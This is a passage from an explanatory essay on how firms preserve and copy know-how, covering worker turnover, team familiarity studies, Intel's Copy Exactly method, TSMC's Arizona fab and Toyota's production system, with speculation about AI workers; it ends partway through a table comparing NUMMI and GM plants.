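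The study is limited because the evening crew joined a plant that was already running well, where engineers had solved the early problems and a day crew could answer questions. The term "plant workers" also leaves out many of the people who might hold the knowledge. The second shift's fast start shows that the plant could use what it had learned without the day crew present, but it can't show whether that knowledge was in the equipment, the written procedures or the engineers' heads. If it was mostly in the engineers' heads, a buyer of the plant who lost them would lose most of the knowledge too.

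Defects also measure only one part of performance. A crew might match another's quality but know less about what to do when a supplier sends the wrong parts or a robot breaks down. A large carmaker owned the plant and had good systems for recording faults and acting on them. The Mumbai weavers lacked such systems, and firms without them probably leave more know-how with individual workers.

### What goes when people leave

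A study of electronics factories seems to contradict the finding from the car plant. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) used staffing, pay and productivity data from the supply chain of a major consumer electronics company. They found that turnover weakened relationships and knowledge sharing among people on the same assembly line, which made it harder for them to coordinate. Using public estimates of unit costs, they estimated that turnover added $206 million to $274 million in direct expenses.

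The two results are compatible because the workers changed in different ways. The car plant brought in a whole crew, who could settle into a common way of working. On the electronics lines, strangers replaced people who left, so those who remained had to keep adjusting, much as they would to a new operator in Nelson and Winter's crane. Equipment and procedures can preserve what a plant has learned about making a product even while turnover damages what the workers know about each other.

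Few studies separate the effect of workers leaving from that of skills fading in those who stay. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* does so using records of ambulance companies and their staff, which allow each worker's experience to be compared with the company's. Both turnover and skill decay contributed to forgetting, with turnover having about twice the effect. The ratio may be different in a factory, since an ambulance crew depends heavily on its members' skill and much less on equipment that another worker can take over.

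### Workers whose memory can be saved

A company that saved its AI workers along with their notes could avoid both kinds of loss. By the original estimate for the Liberty yards, a year's interruption would erase almost everything human workers had learned, so this would be a huge advantage. If Thompson is right, little was forgotten at those yards, and saving AI workers would have prevented little loss there.

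The gain would also depend on what caused the measured loss. If half of Benkard's 4 percent monthly loss came from people leaving or getting out of practice, and half from changes in the airplane, the machines and the parts, saved memory would remove only the first half. Monthly retention would rise to 98 percent, and 78 percent of the knowledge would still be useful after a year instead of 61 percent. The program would still store the other 22 percent, but it would no longer apply to the airplane the company was making.

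In a plant like the one Levitt and colleagues studied, a second shift of AI workers might gain little from being exact copies of the first, because the second human shift already started at close to the first shift's level. Copying would help more where staff turn over quickly or must learn a lot about one another. In a pizza chain, copying could spread a useful trick from one store to all the others overnight, but rival owners would still have to agree to share it.

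Permanent memory could do harm by preserving wrong lessons. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which people draw a convincing lesson from experience but get the cause wrong. When business is good, almost any routine seems to work, so a firm may become attached to habits that had nothing to do with its success. They also describe a "competency trap", in which a firm gets good results from an inferior method, keeps practicing it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Human turnover sometimes removes such habits by accident. A company that saved its AI workers' memories would need another way to question them, such as trying a rival method long enough to get past poor results in the first weeks.

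## How much of a team's performance belongs to no single member

Coordination suffered when strangers replaced experienced workers on the electronics lines that Moon and colleagues studied. The newcomers may have known less than the people they replaced, or the problem may have been that nobody had worked with them before. A new firm that wants to reproduce a team's performance can hire equally good people one at a time if that performance depends only on individual ability, but if part of it depends on the members having worked together, the firm has to hire them as a group or wait while strangers get used to each other.

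### What Felin and Foss object to

In *Organizational Routines* (2004), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argue that research on routines has come to neglect individuals. They complain that Nelson and Winter describe one person's skill and then treat a routine as the organization's equivalent, which Felin and Foss consider a metaphor rather than an explanation. They argue that only people act, and that people differ in talent, experience and aims before they ever join a firm. Earlier theorists such as Herbert Simon started from what individual members know and decide. Felin and Foss say that because Nelson and Winter and most of their successors did not, the field has no agreed definition or measure of routines and little idea of where they come from. Winter himself has said that the origins of routines deserve far more attention.

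Their most damaging point is that a researcher may credit a firm's routines for success that comes from the people who join it. If one laboratory keeps discovering more drugs than its rivals, the reason may simply be that it has better scientists, since promising scientists have every reason to join the best laboratory available.

In the blog post *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, Foss (2006) adds that firms can be slow to change for reasons unrelated to routines, such as managers' biases or a deadlock between factions. Foss calls routines "semi-mystical entities" and thinks talk of them distracts from conscious choice.

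Neither of them denies that routines exist. Abel, Felin and Foss (2007), in *Building Micro-foundations for the Routines, Capabilities, and Performance Links*, accept the word as useful shorthand for complicated patterns of individual action and interaction. In their model, a routine gets people to take account of how their work affects everyone else's. This brings them closer to Nelson and Winter than the rhetoric suggests, since the crane example also involves only individuals, two people who each know half of a code. The remaining dispute is over how much performance a team loses when its members keep their skills but change partners.

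Commenting on Foss's post, the economist Peter Klein asked what test could settle the matter. One could imagine testing whether a firm's success comes from its brand by replacing the whole workforce and keeping the brand. But routines are supposed to exist both apart from any individual and in the people who perform them, so replacing everybody would destroy the routines too.

Reshuffling people gets around this problem. Let a₁ be what the first member of a three-person team would contribute in any team, and let c₁₂ be what the first and second members add because they have worked together. As a rough model,

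performance = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃.

Replacing everybody changes all six terms. Reshuffling members among many such teams changes only the c's and leaves the total of the a's unchanged, so if the average team gets worse, the change in the c's must be the cause. Real performance won't be an exact sum of these terms, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact formula.

### Radios and card games

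Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) ran almost exactly this test when they taught students to assemble transistor radios, training some in groups and others alone. Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1998) describe that experiment and two later ones more fully in *Training People to Work in Groups*.

The first experiment involved 90 business students in groups of three. An experimenter showed them how to build a radio by fitting dozens of components into a circuit board and wiring them together, then gave them up to half an hour to practice. Half the groups practiced together on one radio. In the other half, each student trained separately on their own radio. A week later, every group wrote down the procedure from memory and then built a radio without notes. The groups that had trained together remembered more and made about 60 percent fewer assembly errors, although they were no faster.

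Moreland and colleagues attribute the difference to transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea by studying couples, who often rely on each other to remember things. In a radio group, one student might remember where the components went and another how to wire them. Together they know more than either could alone, provided each knows when to ask the other and believes the answer.

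Videotapes of the groups at work supported this explanation. In groups that had trained together, members specialized more in what they remembered, coordinated better and trusted each other's knowledge of radios more. Once the researchers took these three things into account, the type of training no longer made a significant difference to the number of errors. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of errors, because judges rated the groups while watching them build the radios, and a group making few mistakes will probably look well coordinated whatever the cause.

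The second experiment, with 186 students, tested other explanations. Some students trained together but learned at the end of the session that they would build the test radio with different people. If group training had only taught them how to work in groups, they should still have done well, but they did no better than students who had trained alone. Others trained alone and then wrote a short quiz for the university as a team-building exercise. They felt more like a group afterward, but this didn't improve their radios. Groups that trained together and stayed together made about half as many errors as the others.

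In the third experiment, 78 students who expected to build a radio in a group had to build one alone instead. Those who had trained together did slightly worse on average than those who had trained apart, though the difference was not significant. But they had a more accurate idea of who in their group was good at what. So group training helped only when people worked with those they had trained with.

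This is hard to explain if a team's performance is just the sum of its members' abilities. The students were assigned to groups at random, so better students could not have chosen better groups. But as Felin and Foss would insist, everything the students knew about one another was still individual knowledge, even though it was useful only with particular partners.

An experiment with cards suggests that people can also store their half of a routine as habit. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly. The pairs settled into interlocking sequences of moves, with one player's action prompting the other's. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player kept their own part in procedural memory, the fairly automatic memory that people use for skills and find hard to put into words. Egidi (1994), in *Routines,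 hierarchies of problems, procedural behaviour*, repeated the experiment with many pairs, and explains that each player had to work out intermediate goals and coordinate with the partner to reach the final one.

Felin and Foss accept the pairs' slow adaptation when the game changed in this experiment as evidence about skill and inertia in teams, but they think its implications for firms are unclear. That is fair, since a card game is very different from factory work. But Cohen and Bacdayan supply something Felin and Foss say is missing, an account of a joint routine that starts with what each individual has learned.

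### Surgeons and programmers

Findings about students who have known each other for an hour may not apply well to professionals, who bring years of individual skill to a job. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later research, in workplaces as well as laboratories, has consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. Some of the most useful field studies follow the same people into different teams.

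Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operate at several hospitals. They found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but not with the number performed at other hospitals. In a passage that Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, they conclude that surgeons can't fully carry their performance from one hospital to another, and offer preliminary evidence that this is because surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's assets.

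Those assets could include the equipment and the layout of the operating room as well as the nurses and anesthesiologists, so the result doesn't isolate teamwork. A hospital might also send more patients to a surgeon who already does well there. Still, better surgeons joining better hospitals can't easily explain why a surgeon's practice at one hospital doesn't seem to help that surgeon at another.

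Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) measured familiarity between colleagues more directly, using personnel records from the Indian software company Wipro. For each team, they calculated the average number of times that each pair of members had worked together. A team of four has six pairs. If three of those pairs have each done two projects together and the others have done none, the team's familiarity is 6/6 = 1. Three more joint projects, by any of the pairs, would raise it by 50 percent.

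In *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, Huckman and Staats (2013) report on a study of 1,004 software projects and 11,376 employees. When team members' familiarity with one another over the previous three years rose by 50 percent, software defects fell by 19 percent and deviations from budget by 30 percent. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of either the team members or the project manager. In a later study of audit and consulting teams, clients rated performance about 10 percent higher when familiarity was high.

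Managers didn't form these teams at random. They may have kept together people who already worked well together, in which case familiarity would be partly a result of good performance. The radio experiments make it likely that familiarity causes some of the effect, but the 19 percent is probably a measure of association rather than of what a manager would gain by keeping a team together.

Huckman and Staats also cite a NASA study in which tired flight crews who had flown together made about half as many errors as rested crews who had not. Rest is an advantage each pilot has individually, and the tired crews' familiarity with each other more than made up for the lack of it.

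### Inventors who lose a partner

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied inventors whose partners had died, because death ends a partnership without anyone choosing to end it. Using US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012, they found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and 14,150 surviving inventors who had shared a patent with one of them. For comparison, they matched each dead inventor with a living one of the same age and with the same number of patent applications, and followed 13,350 partners of these living inventors.

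The two groups of partners were on similar paths before the deaths and diverged afterward. Eight years later, the survivors' total earnings were 4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, or about $7,000 a year for the average survivor. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was down 15 percent.

When a collaborator dies, the survivor loses both that person's own knowledge (an a in the formula) and the working relationship (a c). If only the a mattered, an equally able replacement should have made up the loss. Jaravel and colleagues also found that the effect was greater for pairs who had collaborated intensively, and that most of it concerned the patents they could no longer produce together. Exceptionally successful inventors did not account for the average loss. The value of a collaboration seemed to grow as the two worked together, and the evidence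 did not fit the idea that some pairs suit each other from the start.

Jaravel and colleagues found no loss among inventors who shared only an employer with the person who died. For this kind of work, a few close collaborators seem to hold the shared knowledge, rather than the firm as a whole. A company that wanted this knowledge might only need to hire those collaborators together.

Bankruptcy can separate collaborators while leaving each person's knowledge intact. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Many past collaborators moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. They may have been the pairs who benefited most from staying together, so this doesn't show that every separated team would have done well if it had stayed together.

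### Rebuilding the links, and getting stuck in them

The part of a team's performance that belongs to no single member can be rebuilt very quickly. The students who trained together to build radios formed a useful transactive memory in a session of about an hour. Breaking up their groups also did limited damage. The reshuffled students lost the extra benefit of having trained together, but they could still build a radio about as well as students who had trained alone.

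The inventors hadn't made up their loss after eight years, but this probably overstates how long it takes two people to learn to work together. Inventors rarely take on new partners. In the comparison group, new partners accounted for only a quarter of later patents. A survivor might therefore go years without a close collaborator, whereas a factory manager can fill a vacancy quickly. For most production work, a reasonable guess is that strangers need weeks or months to learn to work together. That would delay a new firm but would be unlikely to stop it.

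Partners can also know each other too well. Huckman and Staats mention a study of professional basketball in which familiarity reduced bad passes, but teams with too much of it committed more errors, perhaps because opponents could predict their moves. They also warn that people who work together for too long can become stale, and that creative work may benefit more from new colleagues than familiar ones. Cohen and Bacdayan's card players similarly carried their joint habits into situations where those habits no longer worked.

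But people can also notice that a joint habit has stopped working. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) describes four years of observing a university's student housing department. Feldman chose routines that seemed unlikely to change, such as annual hiring, and found that most of them were changing substantially. Applicants for jobs in the residence halls had applied to each hall separately and might receive several offers. The staff replaced this with one application, central screening and a single offer. Feldman's account partly supports Foss, since it includes the staff's conscious choices in the routine without reducing the routine to separate individuals.

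### What identical copies would start with

These studies suggest that team knowledge consists largely of knowing who knows what, sharing a shorthand, and trusting one another's competence. Identical copies of one AI would start with some of this, but less than one might expect given how alike they are.

At first, the copies would all know the same things, so none would need to find out what the others knew. But they would also have no specialists to consult, and the radio groups did well partly because their members remembered different things. The copies would benefit from dividing up knowledge only after they had done different work, and they would then need to keep track of who had learned what. A good directory might be enough. Moreland and colleagues suggest that a manager could tell workers about each other's knowledge, and software could keep a directory up to date more easily than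 a manager could.

Copies would find shorthand easier at first, because sender and receiver would have learned the language from the same training and would probably interpret an ambiguous message in much the same way. They would still have to learn whatever was specific to the site, such as what its human workers' gestures meant, unless their owner had copied a team that already knew it.

Trust is the hardest of the three to judge. Members of the radio groups accepted one another's suggestions with less argument, which saved trouble because they had a fairly accurate idea of who was good at what. Copies would have good reason to think one another equally skilled, but because they share blind spots, a team of copies that trusted one another could make a wiring mistake without any member objecting.

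## How Intel and TSMC copy a working factory

A chip factory, or fab, can employ thousands of people, who run machines whose effects on each other nobody fully understands. Intel in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan have still copied whole fabs. Intel reproduced its original fab down to the bends in the pipes, and TSMC sent hundreds of experienced people to the new site. Both cases test Nelson and Winter's claim that a firm can copy a routine without understanding it, as long as it has a template to consult.

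### What Intel learned from Japan

Chip makers build circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, by repeating a few kinds of step many times. They deposit a layer of material, use light to print a pattern on it and etch away what they don't need. A flaw at any step can ruin a chip, so chip makers track their yield, the share of chips that work.

In the 1970s Intel's yields were routinely between 10 and 20 percent, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019), a history that draws heavily on interviews with Intel's managers and engineers. Intel could afford such low yields because it was usually first to sell a new kind of chip, charged a high price for it, and moved on to the next chip when competitors caught up.

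Japanese firms made this strategy much harder to sustain. By 1986 their average yield was about 75 percent, roughly 15 points above the American average for similar chips. The manager of Intel's Tokyo sales office had been telling colleagues about the Japanese plants for years, but the people who ran Intel's factories didn't believe it until they saw the plants. In 1983 Intel was short of capacity and decided to pay Japanese firms to make its older products. Oki and Sanyo wanted the business, so they let Intel's engineers inspect their factories. The engineers found yields of around 90 percent.

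By mid-1984 Intel had raised its yields to about 50 percent, but its equipment still ran only a fifth of the time. Japanese competitors then cut the price of Intel's most profitable kind of memory chip by 90 percent in nine months, and Intel lost money for a year and a half. Craig Barrett, who took over manufacturing in 1985, closed the least productive factories and sent engineers and managers for long stays at Oki and Sanyo. In the talk *Copy Exactly* (Stanford eCorner, 2009), Barrett recalls concluding that the Japanese were applying ordinary engineering and statistics with more discipline, and were doing nothing very sophisticated or secret.

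Intel also learned from Japanese plants to remove possible sources of defects without waiting for proof that they mattered. Its engineers used to look for a type of defect and prove that it lowered the yield before removing the source. Japanese plants cleaned everything, including the chemicals and the gas lines. Intel adopted this approach in the mid-1980s, and by the early 1990s it had caught up with its main Japanese competitors.

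In Nelson and Winter's terms this was imitation, but the outsider got a good look at the template by becoming a customer. An AI with money could also place orders, but Intel's visitors already ran their own fabs and knew what to look for.

### Why each new plant had to learn again

Intel's factories could learn from Japan more easily than from each other. Barrett remembers half a dozen large plants that nominally used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes. Each plant manager had absolute control, and moving a product from one plant to another was almost impossible.

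The same independence slowed the introduction of new processes. A plant that received a new process could choose its own equipment and methods, as long as its chips matched a list of measurements. Engineers treated the transfer as a chance to correct the process's shortcomings. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a master's thesis based on work inside Intel, describes the result, which people there called the "Intel U". Yields were high at the plant that developed the process, fell when another plant took it over, and recovered as that plant solved its problems.

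In one generation of chips, the receiving plant took about a year to match the original's yield, and a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months. Each plant went through much the same learning curve on its own. According to Fong, Intel replaced its manufacturing processes every two to two and a half years, so a year of poor yields used up a large part of a process's useful life.

These plants all had a template, since the original was running in the same company and its engineers would answer questions. But the new plants differed from the original in so many ways that engineers learned little by comparing them. If a new plant has different furnaces and pumps and a different cleaning schedule, its engineers can't tell which difference is causing the trouble.

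Intel also needed a better process to copy. Its development engineers had long worked out new processes on the production lines, where they competed with production staff for the same machines. In the early 1980s they felt pressed to hand over processes that weren't ready. After Intel stopped making one type of memory chip, it turned a plant in Oregon into a development site that worked almost like a full factory. Engineers there improved each process until its yields were high before passing it on, so the other plants then had a working factory to copy.

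### Copying what nobody understands

Barrett called 21 senior manufacturing managers to a meeting and told them that all the factories would become identical. When one asked whether they could vote on it, Barrett agreed but said that he had 22 votes.

Intel named the new method Copy Exactly. Its main rule was to copy everything that might affect the process or the way people ran it. Engineers could make an exception only if an exact copy was physically impossible, as with the different mains voltage in Europe, or if a change offered an overwhelming competitive advantage. They then compared the new plant with the original at four levels:

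1. **Physical inputs.** These included temperatures, pressures and gas flows, as well as the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it.
2. **Process steps.** Engineers measured what each step produced, such as the thickness of a film.
3. **Modules.** They built small test structures that took several steps to make, such as capacitors, and compared how they performed.
4. **Products.** They compared the characteristics of the finished chips.

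The new plant had to pass statistical tests at one level before moving to the next. When something failed to match, engineers had to find the cause, going back to the inputs if necessary. Intel forbade them to compensate by adjusting something else.

If a film comes out slightly too thin, an engineer could correct the thickness by leaving the wafer in the furnace a little longer. But if the furnace is running cool, this adjustment would hide the only sign of the problem. The thicker film may still differ from the original in some way that nobody measures, and the difference may ruin the chip several steps later.

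Intel's engineers found this hard to accept. Some asked why they couldn't use a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line if the pressure was the same. The company answered that the two setups might behave alike in good conditions, but only an identical setup was sure to match the original when the equipment aged or its surroundings changed.

This attention to detail was expensive but rational. As circuits shrank, the air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water began to affect the results. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. Air pressure was one of Nelson and Winter's examples of a condition that nobody notices. Intel's engineers couldn't list all such conditions, so they copied anything that might matter.

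Copying nearly everything also makes the remaining faults easier to find. If a new plant differs from the original in n ways, and either a single difference or a combination of two could be causing a fault, the number of possible causes is

n + n(n − 1)/2.

If each possible cause is either a single difference or a pair of differences, a plant with 40 differences has 820 causes to consider, while a plant with two has three. Including combinations of three differences would widen the gap.

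In one early transfer, for example, a subtle fault was damaging the fine metal wiring on the chips. Because the new plant was nearly identical, engineers only had to review the few exceptions they had allowed and look for mistakes in the copying. They soon had two suspects, and an experiment on test wafers identified the cause within a week. Somebody had made a typing error when entering a process recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old method.

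The first two factories to use the full method matched the development plant's yields from the start, and all three then improved together. By 1998 Intel routinely expected a new factory to match the original from its first test wafer. Lécuyer reports that new factories had previously taken two years to match it.

Intel's average yield rose from roughly 50 percent in 1985 to more than 80 percent in 1992, but much of the increase probably had causes other than Copy Exactly, since Intel also cleaned up and automated its plants and trained its engineers in statistics during those years. The fast starts at new plants are better evidence for Copy Exactly. Most of that evidence comes from Intel's own people, although they would have had trouble hiding a year of bad yields from one another.

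When Intel copied the process for its 486 processor from Oregon to a plant in Arizona, it copied the building, the cleanroom, the organization and the safety rules. According to Lécuyer, only the workforce was different. As with the second shift at the car plant, people who had not developed the process could soon run it well. But Intel's newcomers could call on the engineers in Oregon, so the case doesn't show that the building and the documents would have been enough on their own.

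### Keeping the copies alike

Two identical factories will become different if their engineers improve them separately. Under Copy Exactly, no plant manager could change the process alone. A company board reviewed each proposal, and all the plants then made the approved changes together. During a transfer, the development line and the new plant normally made each change within a week of each other. Suppliers had to test improvements to their machines and materials on the development line first. Engineers from development and production inspected each other's lines and reported any differences.

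Production engineers had taken pride in raising yields, but Intel now judged them on how faithfully they copied someone else's work. Many complained, and some resigned.

Fong followed one small proposal through the reviews. Intel's furnaces could hold a second batch of wafers in a rack inside the machine while the first batch was heating. Engineers had to decide whether to start the second batch automatically or wait until someone had measured the first. Starting automatically would save time, but a furnace that had drifted out of adjustment would then ruin two batches instead of one. The development plant favored starting automatically. The other plants thought the risk was too high, and the engineers' joint committee chose to wait.

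When the review board considered the cautious version, one member asked whether wafers might collect dust in the rack. Intel had been using these racks for two generations of its process, but none of its earlier review papers had any data on this. An experiment found slightly more particles on wafers in the rack than on wafers stored elsewhere, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone else then asked whether heat from the furnace might grow an unwanted layer of oxide on the waiting wafers. A second experiment, on 25 wafers, found no growth, and the board approved the change.

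So a company famous for its documentation had used a piece of equipment for years without any record that it was harmless. Fong points out that someone may already have done the dust test, but engineers had no good way to search the old papers and got copies from colleagues who happened to have kept them. The new rule also took effect smoothly because several technicians on each shift had used the racks before. An AI could have searched the papers in seconds, but if nobody had done the test, the AI would have had to do it too.

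Intel warned against using Copy Exactly to develop a new process, because engineers need to experiment freely during development. It also let established factories try improvements at one site before spreading them to others. The method can reproduce a good factory quickly, but engineers have to build the first one another way. It will also reproduce the first factory's undiscovered faults, much as copies of one AI would share its blind spots.

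### The same rule in franchises

Barrett compared Copy Exactly to McDonald's, whose French fries taste the same everywhere. The comparison suggests that the rule might also help simple businesses, where a new owner can see most of what matters. Gabriel Szulanski, Sidney Winter and their co-authors studied franchises, including Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal and business services shops, and found that early departures from the template hurt new outlets.

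This is more surprising than the result in chip factories, because a local owner presumably knows the neighborhood better than the chain does and should be able to improve on a standard shop. But a new owner doesn't know which parts of the shop depend on each other. If sales are poor after several changes, the owner can't tell which change is to blame, just as Intel's old plants couldn't. An owner who copies first can make changes later, one at a time, and compare the results with those of a working shop.

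The evidence from franchises is weaker in one respect, because owners choose whether to follow the template, and those who depart from it early may be less careful in general or already struggling. Intel ordered all its plants to copy, so differences between managers are less likely to explain its results.

Copying the template at the start also doesn't give an outlet everything the chain knows. The pizza stores in Pennsylvania shared a franchise but learned only from stores with the same owner.

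### TSMC's new workforce in Arizona

TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Apple and Nvidia. In 2020 it announced it would build in the United States, and it modeled its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, on its campus in Tainan, Taiwan. This was a harder test than copying from Oregon to Arizona, because the new workforce was in another country and had different expectations about work.

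TSMC began training people well before its first U.S. fab was ready. In August 2022, several hundred young Americans were learning the work at its fab in Tainan, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Each newcomer learned beside people who already did the job, almost exactly as Nelson and Winter described.

TSMC first ran into serious trouble while building the plant. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production from late 2024 to 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that its chairman, Mark Liu, said there were too few skilled workers and that the company might bring technicians from Taiwan to train workers. The project was short of people to install equipment in a chip plant, a specialized job that few Americans had done. Quartz, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC was sending more than 500 experienced workers.

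A lack of know-how was probably only part of the problem. Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*, also mentions problems with safety and management at the site, and TSMC didn't reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023. TSMC therefore had some incentive to blame the workers' skills.

TSMC also kept many experienced people at the plant after construction. In August 2024, about half of its 2,200 workers had come from Taiwan, according to a New York Times article reposted on SemiWiki. By May 2025, the plant had 3,000 employees, and more than half were American hires. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) adds that most of the Taiwanese workers were there temporarily to train new employees. The workforce was therefore only partly new, and the experienced workers were leaving gradually.

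TSMC adapted its Taiwanese working customs for its Arizona site. In Taiwan, it may call employees in for an emergency in the middle of the night, and The New York Times reported that some Americans quit after disagreements over what the company expected. TSMC held fewer meetings and trained its managers to communicate better. Richard Liu, the site's director of employee relations, told the newspaper that success in Taiwan didn't mean the company could bring its Taiwanese practices to Arizona, according to Taiwan News.

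### How well the Arizona copy works

In April 2024 the plant made its first engineering wafers, which test the process before production for sale. By October its yield was reportedly about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Hawkins reported, citing a participant, that Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American division, gave this figure in a webinar. TSMC declined to comment on it directly.

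TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* makes the more modest claim that the plant entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, ahead of schedule, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. By this account, TSMC met the target it had abandoned in 2023.

Both figures come from TSMC, which was waiting for the US government to finalize $6.6 billion in grants when Cassidy spoke. The company hasn't published the yields themselves. A lead of 4 points could also come from newer equipment, or from making a narrower range of products in the early months. But a plant with serious problems would have had trouble supplying customers in volume. The copy probably works about as well as the original, though it is less certain that it works better.

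If so, good yields did not depend on the customs that TSMC relaxed, at least while half the staff were from Taiwan. Intel's rule was to copy everything because nobody knew what mattered. TSMC's experience suggests that managers can sometimes change how people work together without disrupting the physical process. However, three Taiwanese employees told The New York Times that they didn't know whether their lighter workload would last once the plant was in full production.

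Good yields have not made the plant cheap to run. TSMC's American subsidiary earned NT$4.232 billion, about US$140 million, in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025), which cites the Commercial Times. These profits are a poor measure of know-how, because the subsidiary was also paying to build more plants. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

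TSMC still expects higher costs abroad. In October 2026 it forecast that its new overseas plants would reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points for the year, and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years. The figures are in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call. Wages and construction costs could account for much of this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are worse at making chips.

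### The next plants and a newcomer

As of December 2026, TSMC is installing equipment in its second Arizona fab, which should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC originally planned to start production there in 2026, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028 before moving the date forward again. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the latest change to strong customer demand. The schedule therefore depends on how much TSMC wants the capacity as well as on how hard the plant is to copy.

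TSMC has begun building the third fab, and Chen reported that its equipment should start to arrive in September 2027. The company is also preparing the site for a fourth. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and Wei expected this to pay for at least four more plants.

On the same call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts." TSMC benefits if rivals believe this, and the estimate includes developing the process, which a plant that copies an existing process can skip. In Arizona, about four years passed between the announcement and volume production, and only the last six to eight months came after the first engineering wafers.

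A newcomer such as Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip factory, has no plant of its own to copy. In October 2026, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He was open to different forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC would have to run the factory. If the talks succeed on those terms, the newcomer will have a factory without having to acquire the routine, though the talks don't prove that a well-funded newcomer can't learn to make advanced chips.

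### What an AI could copy

Intel and TSMC were each able to copy a process that nobody fully understood because they had a working factory and people who knew it. An AI directing either company could use the same method, and might do it faster. It could check thousands of measurements against the original factory's at once, spot a typing error in an hour instead of a week, and search every review paper the company had ever written.

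It would save less time on the rest. In Arizona, most of the four years went into preparing and building the plant and installing its equipment, before the first wafer. Better planning might have avoided some of the delay, but the company would still have needed people or robots able to install the machines.

For Copy Exactly, Intel wrote down far more than most manufacturers do, including hose lengths and pipe shapes, because it couldn't tell which details mattered. An AI that stole those records would know much of what Nelson and Winter expected to stay hidden in the plant. But it would also need the same machines from the same suppliers, and when its chips failed for a reason that wasn't in the records, it would have no working plant to compare with its own.

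## Why carmakers failed to copy Toyota

Intel and TSMC could copy factories that nobody fully understood because they owned the originals. American carmakers wanted to copy factories owned by a competitor, Toyota, which let them visit. *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) reports that hundreds of thousands of executives had toured Toyota's plants by the late 1990s. General Motors (GM) even owned half of a California plant that Toyota ran. Yet GM needed more than two decades to adopt Toyota's methods consistently, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014).

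### How Toyota builds cars

The Toyota Production System organizes a factory so that faults show up quickly and people fix their causes. A department makes more parts only when the next department sends back a card, called a kanban, to ask for them. Stocks of parts are small, so trouble in one department soon holds up the next, and nobody can ignore it for long.

Workers can also stop the assembly line. Anyone who notices a problem pulls an andon cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem within about a minute, the line stops. GM's plants traditionally didn't allow this, and relied on inspectors to find faults in finished cars.

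Toyota specifies each job in detail. At its plant in Kentucky, a worker installs the right front seat of a Camry in seven tasks and 55 seconds. Marks on the floor divide the work area into tenths, so if the car passes the sixth mark while the worker is still on the fourth task, everyone can see that something is wrong. The worker may need more training, or the instructions may need to change. In a typical American plant, some workers tightened each bolt as they went and others tightened them all at the end, so when a seat came loose, it was hard to tell whether the method was to blame.

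Workers help write and revise these instructions. At the California plant, teams set their own standards but had to agree on them with the other shift and neighboring teams. GM had employed 82 industrial engineers at the same site, while the new plant had none setting work methods.

### The same workers under new management

In 1982 GM closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, one of its worst. On a typical day, 20 to 25 percent of the workers were absent, and more than 700 grievances were outstanding. GM and Toyota reopened the plant in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler 1992) reports that about 85 percent of the first 2,200 hourly workers came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership.

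Toyota used its Takaoka plant in Japan as the template for NUMMI and replicated it closely. It sent 450 team and group leaders to Takaoka for three weeks of classes and work on the line, and they then trained the other workers. At least 30 Toyota managers and coordinators stayed at NUMMI in Fremont for three to five years.

John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared the plants:

| | GM Fremont, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Takaoka |
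|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor per car | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours adjusted for differences in cars and equipment | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability index from *Consumer Reports* | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

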